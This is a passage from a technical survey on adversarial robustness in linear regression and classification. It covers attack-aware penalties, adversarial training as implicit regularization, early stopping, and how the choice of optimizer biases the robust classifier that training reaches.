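These budgets cannot be changes per pixel. An attacker who could change every pixel by 1 could turn any image into any other, so no classifier could have a lower robust error than one that always gives the same answer. The reported errors are only about 0.2% to 1.2%. In the theory's units, the change per pixel is ε/√784 = ε/28, or about 0.036 and 0.071 for the two budgets. That is about 9 and 18 levels out of 256 grey levels.

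The errors are far below 50%, so this test avoids the main weakness of the synthetic comparisons. But the test set had only 1,000 images, so an error of 1.2% is 12 images, and the penalties differ by only a handful of misclassified images.

The penalties also differed in strength. Vilucchio and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for every order and did not tune it. For a weight of 0.1, the penalty terms |w|, w² and |w|³ are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the ℓ1 penalty was effectively much stronger than the others. The experiment can't separate the benefit of its shape from the benefit of its strength. (The written settings list the orders as 1, 2 and ∞, but the plots show 1, 2 and 3.)

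### The teacher and the data covariance

In both matrix-norm experiments, the data and the teacher weights were isotropic, so the attack was the only reason to penalise one block more than the other. In real problems there are usually other reasons, such as anisotropic data or teacher weights.

Even without an attack, the best quadratic penalty need not be Euclidean. In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) studied penalties wᵀΣww for least squares in the proportional limit, with more features than examples. They allowed any covariance for the data and the teacher weights, and looked for the best Σw among matrices that share eigenvectors with the data covariance.

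If λ is tuned, the best entry of Σw in each direction is the inverse of the teacher's variance there, so directions in which the teacher weights tend to be large should get a weak penalty. This does not depend on the noise level or the data covariance. It matches a Bayesian argument in which a quadratic penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights, and the best penalty corresponds to the correct prior.

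If λ goes to zero instead, training returns the weights with the smallest penalty among those that fit the examples exactly. The data covariance then matters. Wu and Xu split the error into a part due to label noise and a part due to missing information about the teacher. A penalty equal to the data covariance minimises the first part, and one equal to the inverse of the teacher's variance minimises the second. The best penalty therefore depends on how noisy the labels are.

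A badly shaped penalty can make the best λ negative. Wu and Xu proved that this happens with ordinary ridge when label noise is low enough and the teacher weights are largest in the directions where the data vary most. A negative λ partly undoes shrinkage along useful directions.

Their results concern regression without an attack, but the same consideration applies under attack. Suppose the attack matrix has entries proportional to 4 and 1 on two equal blocks, and the teacher's variances on those blocks are in the ratio 4 to 1 or 1 to 4. The table gives robust errors for the linear loss with isotropic data, α = 1 and ε = 0.2.

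| Penalty on exposed block, other block | Larger teacher weights in exposed block | Larger teacher weights in other block |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 (dual norm) | 43.3% | 32.5% |
| 1, 1 (Euclidean) | 38.1% | 35.0% |
| 1, 4 (reversed) | 37.4% | 45.2% |

The dual norm is the worst of the three penalties when the labels depend mostly on the exposed features, because it suppresses the information the classifier needs. It is the best when the labels depend mostly on the other features. In both columns, the best penalty is the one that Wu and Xu's rule would select without considering the attack.

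Under a stronger attack, the penalty has to take account of both. Repeating the break-even calculation with general variances gives a best penalty, in direction j, proportional to

Υⱼ/(ψⱼtⱼ),

where Υⱼ is the attack eigenvalue, ψⱼ the data variance and tⱼ the teacher's variance. The numerator measures exposure and the denominator is the feature's usefulness. If the data and the teacher are isotropic, this is the dual norm. Without an attack, the corresponding calculation gives 1/tⱼ, in agreement with Wu and Xu. The data covariance, which drops out of their rule when λ is tuned, therefore matters again once there is an attack. This formula holds only for scarce data and weak attacks, and it assumes that all the matrices share eigenvectors.

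The main practical difficulty is that the teacher's variances tⱼ are unknown and hard to estimate from a small labelled sample. The attack matrix is part of the threat that a designer wants to defend against, and unlabelled data can be enough to estimate the covariance. For the case without an attack, Wu and Xu suggest using a power of the data covariance as the penalty matrix and choosing the power by cross-validation. In their experiments, some powers did better than ordinary ridge.

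A designer facing an attack could try penalties between the Euclidean norm and the dual norm and compare their robust errors on held-out data. The search should also include penalties that are weaker on the exposed features, because the dual norm can be the wrong choice when those features matter most for the labels.

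## Does adversarial training already supply the regularizer?

Adversarial training brings the dual norm of the weights into the training loss even without an explicit penalty. Adding a dual-norm penalty may therefore be redundant, and in regression it often is. In classification, adversarial training also changes the loss in a way that no regularizer can reproduce. If the training data are robustly separable, the learned weights also depend on the optimization algorithm.

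### The penalty inside the squared loss

In linear regression, the residual rᵢ is the gap between a label and its prediction. An attacker with budget ε can increase its size to |rᵢ| + ε‖w‖_dual. Squaring this and averaging over the n training examples gives

MSE + 2ε·MAE·‖w‖_dual + ε²‖w‖²_dual,

where MSE is the mean squared residual and MAE the mean absolute residual. Adversarial training is therefore least squares with a linear and a quadratic penalty on the dual norm. The strength of the linear penalty depends on the fit. It is large when residuals are large and vanishes when the model fits the training data exactly.

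*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) studies the case of more features than examples, with linearly independent inputs. Infinitely many weight vectors, called interpolators, then fit every label exactly. The paper proves that adversarial training returns the interpolator with the smallest dual norm for attack budgets up to a threshold. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported this threshold.

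The three-term formula explains why a threshold exists. If the model fits exactly, only ε²‖w‖²_dual remains, so the best exact fit is the one with the smallest dual norm. Allowing small residuals of average size r adds about 2εr‖w‖_dual to the loss, but it also permits smaller weights, which reduce the loss by an amount proportional to ε²r. For small ε the increase is larger than the reduction, so an exact fit is best.

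The threshold is

ε̄ = 1/(n·max|αᵢ|),

where α maximizes αᵀy among vectors for which the attacker's norm of Xᵀα is at most 1, and X has the training inputs as its rows. Take four mutually orthogonal inputs of length 10 under an ℓ2 attack. If the labels are all +1 or −1, ε̄ is 5. Training fits the labels exactly for any smaller budget and returns zero weights for any larger one. If the labels are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the fit is exact up to a budget of about 2.9, and the weights reach zero at about 5.8.

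Ridge regression and the lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to least squares, approach an exact fit only as their penalty goes to zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training instead switched abruptly to an exact fit at the predicted threshold.

Below the threshold, a moderate explicit penalty has no effect. Repeating their argument with an added penalty λ‖w‖²_dual shows that the solution stays the same as long as ε + λ/ε is at most ε̄. In the example with labels ±1 and ε = 2, any λ up to 6 gives the same weights as no penalty.

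The weights returned below the threshold also limit how much an attack at test time can increase the error. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a test attack with budget ε_g raises the root mean squared error by at most ε_g‖ŵ‖_dual. This bound is useful only if the test attack uses the same norm as the training attack. If training assumes an ℓ2 attack and the test attack is ℓ∞, the bound is larger by a factor of √d.

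### Choosing the budget without knowing the noise

For ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty is on the ℓ1 norm, as in the lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues compared ℓ∞ adversarial training with the lasso on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. The two methods gave almost indistinguishable coefficients as the attack budget and the penalty strength varied.

They proved that the two methods trace the same solutions when the labels are positive, the features have mean zero, and the weights are small enough for every residual to stay positive. The MAE then equals the average label, so the strength of the linear penalty doesn't depend on the weights.

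When the MAE does vary, it adjusts the penalty to the noise. The standard error guarantee for the lasso requires a λ proportional to the standard deviation of the label noise, which is usually unknown. Doubling the noise means doubling λ. Under adversarial training, noisier labels raise the MAE and strengthen the penalty without any change to ε. The guarantee of Ribeiro and colleagues holds if ε is greater than

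3‖Xᵀe‖_∞/‖e‖₁,

where e is the vector of noise values. Multiplying all the noise by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. For Gaussian noise, a budget proportional to √(log d/n) times the largest feature value is enough with high probability.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on genetic data from wheat. They did not know the actual noise, so they put random Gaussian numbers into the formula instead. The predictions were comparable to those of a lasso with λ tuned by five-fold cross-validation.

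With noisy labels and enough data, however, this guarantee requires a budget above the interpolation threshold. The two results therefore apply to different budgets, and neither budget has to match the real attacker's. In their experiments, the training budget with the lowest error under attack did not always equal the test budget. Without an explicit penalty, a practitioner has only ε to control both robustness and overfitting.

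### Sharing the budget between examples

The square-root lasso, an older method that also avoids estimating the noise, minimizes the root MSE plus a multiple of the ℓ1 norm. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, September 2026) showed that this method and ℓ∞ adversarial training belong to one family.

The family comes from distributionally robust regression, which minimizes the error under the worst distribution within a given distance of the training data. Stefansson and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance of order p, which measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into another, and allowed only the inputs to move. For p between 2 and infinity, they proved that this problem is equivalent to adversarial training in which the attacker chooses a separate budget tᵢ for each example i,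 with the average of tᵢᵖ at most εᵖ.

At p = ∞, every example has the same maximum budget, as in ordinary adversarial training. At p = 2, the attacker does the most damage by giving each example a budget proportional to its residual. For example, with residuals of 3 and 1, a dual norm of 1 and ε = 1, equal budgets raise the mean squared error from 5 to 10, while proportional budgets of 1.34 and 0.45 raise it to 10.5.

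Changing p from ∞ to 2 in the three-term formula only replaces the MAE with the square root of the MSE. For Gaussian residuals, the MAE is about 80% of the root MSE, so the two penalties are similarly strong at the same ε.

Stefansson and colleagues extended the main results for adversarial regression to the whole family. A budget chosen without knowing the noise gives a prediction error on the training inputs of order 1/√n. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the error improves to order 1/n if the teacher is sparse and the features are not too strongly correlated. Small budgets again lead to an exact fit and large ones to zero weights. These bounds hardly depend on p, so they give no reason to prefer one member of the family. Stefansson and colleagues left the proportional limit to future work.

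### A ridge penalty whose strength depends on the fit

Under an ℓ2 attack, the penalty inside the squared loss behaves like a ridge penalty. Sabelli worked out its strength for single-pass stochastic gradient descent on Gaussian inputs. Let b be the Euclidean length of the weights divided by the root mean squared error without an attack. Up to a factor that changes only the step size, the average update is the same as for ridge regression with strength

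λ_eff = (ε² + 0.80·ε/b)/(1 + 0.80·ε·b).

The constant 0.80 is again √(2/π). At ε = 0.5, the effective penalty is 1.68 for b = 0.25, 0.46 for b = 1 and 0.13 for b = 4. Adversarial training therefore penalizes the weights heavily while errors are large compared with the weights, and less as the fit improves.

If b settles to a constant as training continues, the weights converge in the high-dimensional limit to

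(Σx + λ_eff·I)⁻¹Σxw⋆.

In the earlier example, the data variances are 5 and 0.2 and the teacher weights are (1, 1). With added label noise of variance 0.8, ε = 0.5 and a very small learning rate, b ends up close to 1 and the weights become about 0.92 and 0.30. As in classification, the low-variance direction loses most of its weight. The theorem assumes that b converges. Sabelli shows that when it does, a vanishing learning rate recovers the population-optimal rule of Xing and colleagues.

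A practitioner who knew the final λ_eff could get the same weights with ordinary ridge regression. But λ_eff depends on the noise, the covariance and the teacher, which are usually unknown, and adversarial training sets it automatically.

### Stopping ordinary training early

Gradient descent can also act as a regularizer without any attack in training. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, examined all the rules that ordinary gradient descent passes through on its way from zero weights to the teacher. They assumed Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. After training time t, the weight along an eigenvector with data variance ψ has reached a fraction

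1 − exp(−tψ)

of the teacher's weight. With variances 5 and 0.2, these fractions are 99% and 18% at t = 1. Stopping then suppresses the low-variance direction, much as a ridge penalty proportional to 1/t would.

Low-variance directions are the most exposed to a Euclidean attack. Scetbon and Dohmatob proved that, under such an attack, stopping gradient descent at the best time gives an adversarial risk at most 1.69 times the lowest possible, and exactly the lowest possible on isotropic data.

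The guarantee fails for attacks measured in a matrix norm. The counterexample has two uncorrelated features of unit variance. In one instance, the teacher weights are (0.1, 1), and the attacker can move the first feature by up to 5 but the second by only 0.05. Because the variances are equal, gradient descent learns both weights at the same rate and can only produce shrunken copies of the teacher. The lowest risk among these is about 0.25. Dropping the first feature reduces the risk to about 0.02, because that feature contributes little signal but nearly all of the exposure to the attack. More extreme versions of the example make the ratio between these risks arbitrarily large.

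Rescaling the data solves the problem. Dividing the first feature by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 lets the attacker move both equally far, so the attack becomes Euclidean. The variances are now 0.01 and 100, so gradient descent learns the safe second feature long before the exposed first one.

Multiplying the inputs by Σa^(−1/2), where Σa is the attack matrix, restores the factor of 1.69 for every matrix norm. Scetbon and Dohmatob proved a similar result for ℓp attacks when the features are uncorrelated. For other combinations of norm and covariance, even early stopping on rescaled data can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

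They therefore proposed another method, which works for any norm. It first estimates the teacher and the covariance, then chooses w to minimize

(s + ε‖w‖_dual)², where s = √((w − w⋆)ᵀΣx(w − w⋆)).

The true adversarial risk without label noise differs from this expression only in the coefficient of s·ε‖w‖_dual, which is 1.60 instead of 2. The ratio of this expression to the true risk is largest when s equals ε‖w‖_dual, where it is 4/3.60, or 1.1124 with unrounded constants. The chosen rule's population risk is therefore at most 11.24% above the optimum. With a finite sample, errors in estimating w⋆ and Σx add to this gap.

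The expression inside the square has the same form as the square-root lasso objective, but with the population error instead of the training error and a general dual norm instead of ℓ1. Adding a penalty on the dual norm itself to the root of the squared error is therefore a close substitute for adversarial training in regression.

### What tuning λ cannot reproduce in classification

In classification, an ordinary regularizer can imitate the penalty (P̂/2)·wᵀΣtw that a training attack adds, but not the equal lowering of every margin.

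Tanner and colleagues tested whether the difference matters. They set all the matrices to the identity, which gave the attack's penalty the same shape as their ridge penalty, and for each training budget ε_t chose the λ that minimized the clean error. The clean error still depended on ε_t.

The lowered margins can explain this. If the best total ridge penalty is at least P̂, the practitioner can reach it by adjusting λ, but training still evaluates the loss at lower margins. For the exponential loss e⁻ᵗ, lowering every margin by c only multiplies the loss by eᶜ, which a different λ can offset. The logistic loss, however, changes shape. Its steepness, which scales each example's influence on the weights, is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Lowering both margins by 1 raises these values to 0.50 and 0.12, so the example with the larger margin gains relative influence.

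For small ε_t, Tanner and colleagues approximated adversarial training by the standard loss with two explicit penalties:

Σᵢ g(yᵢwᵀxᵢ/√d) + λ₁√(wᵀΣtw) + λ₂·wᵀΣtw.

As with the squared loss, one penalty is linear in the dual norm and the other is quadratic. The linear penalty does not favour sparse weights the way an ℓ1 penalty does, because √(wᵀΣtw) has no kinks along the coordinate axes except at zero.

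Classifiers trained with the approximate loss had learning curves qualitatively similar to those from adversarial training. But λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the fitted model, in particular on the examples whose margins change sign under attack. The approximate problem was also less numerically stable. The approximation is therefore more useful for interpreting adversarial training than for replacing it.

An explicit penalty with Σw = Σt adds to the one the attack already supplies, so the total becomes (λ + P̂)Σt. This can still help, because the fit determines P̂ and may make it too small. Vilucchio and colleagues compared explicit penalties with the attack already in the training loss and found that the choice of penalty still affected robust error, most strongly when data were scarce.

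### When many classifiers reach zero loss

In regression, a model that fits the data exactly still has an adversarial loss of ε²‖w‖²_dual, so among exact fits, the loss is lowest for the one with the smallest dual norm. In classification with robustly separable data, scaling up any weights that separate the attacked examples drives the logistic loss towards zero, so the separator that training approaches depends on the optimizer. The optimizer's preference for a particular separator is called its implicit bias.

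Tsilivis and colleagues calculated it for steepest descent, a family of algorithms that take the step of a given length that reduces the loss fastest. The algorithms differ in how they measure length. With the ℓ2 norm the method is ordinary gradient descent, and with the ℓ1 norm it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. For the exponential loss, robustly separable data and infinitesimally small steps, they proved that steepest descent in the ℓ_r norm converges in direction to the solution of

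minimize ‖w‖_r, subject to every attacked margin being at least 1.

An equivalent problem is to minimize ‖w‖_r + μ‖w‖_dual, where μ grows with the attack budget, while keeping the ordinary margins at 1 or above. The final classifier therefore depends on both the optimizer's norm and the dual of the attack norm.

A single training example, x = (2, 1) with label +1, shows this for an ℓ∞ attack. If both weights are positive, the margin under attack is (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂.

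| Budget ε | Direction from gradient descent | Direction from coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 to just under 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

As the attack gets stronger, gradient descent's solution approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which coordinate descent finds at every budget. At ε = 2 the attacker can reduce the example's margin to zero. Tsilivis and colleagues proved in general that all these algorithms give the same solution at the largest budget for which the data remain robustly separable. The choice of optimizer therefore matters most at intermediate budgets.

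Steepest descent in the dual norm gives the smallest dual norm at every budget. For an attack matrix Σa, each step is −Σa⁻¹ times the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent on data rescaled by Σa^(−1/2) takes the same steps, so the remedy that Scetbon and Dohmatob proposed for regression uses the same geometry.

But the smallest dual norm is not always the best choice. Tsilivis and colleagues obtained the differences of more than 20 percentage points, with dense teachers and dense inputs, by changing the optimizer, without any explicit penalty. In that setting, coordinate descent did better than gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks, although the two had generalized about equally well in ordinary training. With a sparse teacher, coordinate descent did better even without an attack, and its lead grew under attack. But when the teacher was dense and the inputs had only a few non-zero features, coordinate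 descent did no better than gradient descent, even under attack.

### Changing the model instead of the optimizer

Changing how a model represents its weights can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. Tsilivis and colleagues also wrote each weight as wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and ran ordinary gradient descent on a and b. This model, a diagonal linear network, can represent the same classifiers as before, but gradient descent now favours a small value of Σ(aⱼ² + bⱼ²). For a given wⱼ, the term aⱼ² + bⱼ² is smallest when aⱼ or bⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|, so gradient descent favours a small ℓ1 norm.

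Their proof shows only that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for this minimum. In the simulations with dense inputs, these networks and coordinate descent had the same advantage over gradient descent on a plain linear model.

For nonlinear networks, the theory does not identify the right optimizer. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 2s from 7s under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.2 per pixel. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, which changes every parameter by the same amount. Both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was about 4 percentage points better on test images. This was despite the fact that, in a linear model, sign descent favours weights of equal size, the pattern most exposed to an ℓ∞ attack. For convolutional networks, gradient descent was more robust.

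### How long the optimizer takes

The linear theory describes the limit of endless training, which gradient descent approaches very slowly. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that, on robustly separable data under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent on the logistic loss with any constant step size converges to the separator with the largest Euclidean margin around the attacked examples. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same limit for infinitesimal steps. An earlier proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d.

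After t steps, the distance between the learned direction and its limit is at most of order (ln ln t)/(ln t). Feng and Paudice gave an example in which the distance approaches exactly this ratio. It has two training points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1. Ordinary training on these points converges to the direction (2, 1), and adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 converges to (1, 0). The ratio gives a distance of about 0.19, or 11 degrees, after a million steps, and still 0.12 after a trillion.

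The loss can also fall slowly. On any fixed robustly separable dataset, it eventually decreases at a rate close to 1/t. But for any attack budget and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice constructed a dataset on which the loss after that many steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on the budget. On such data, stopping after a fixed number of steps may give a classifier far from the limit.

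An explicit penalty avoids this dependence on the optimizer and the stopping time. When λ is positive, the regularized loss has its minimum at finite weights, and if that minimum is unique, every optimizer that converges to it returns the same classifier. As λ goes to zero, the minimizer's direction approaches that of the robust separator with the smallest penalty. A small dual-norm penalty therefore selects the same separator as steepest descent in the dual norm run indefinitely, even with a standard optimizer.
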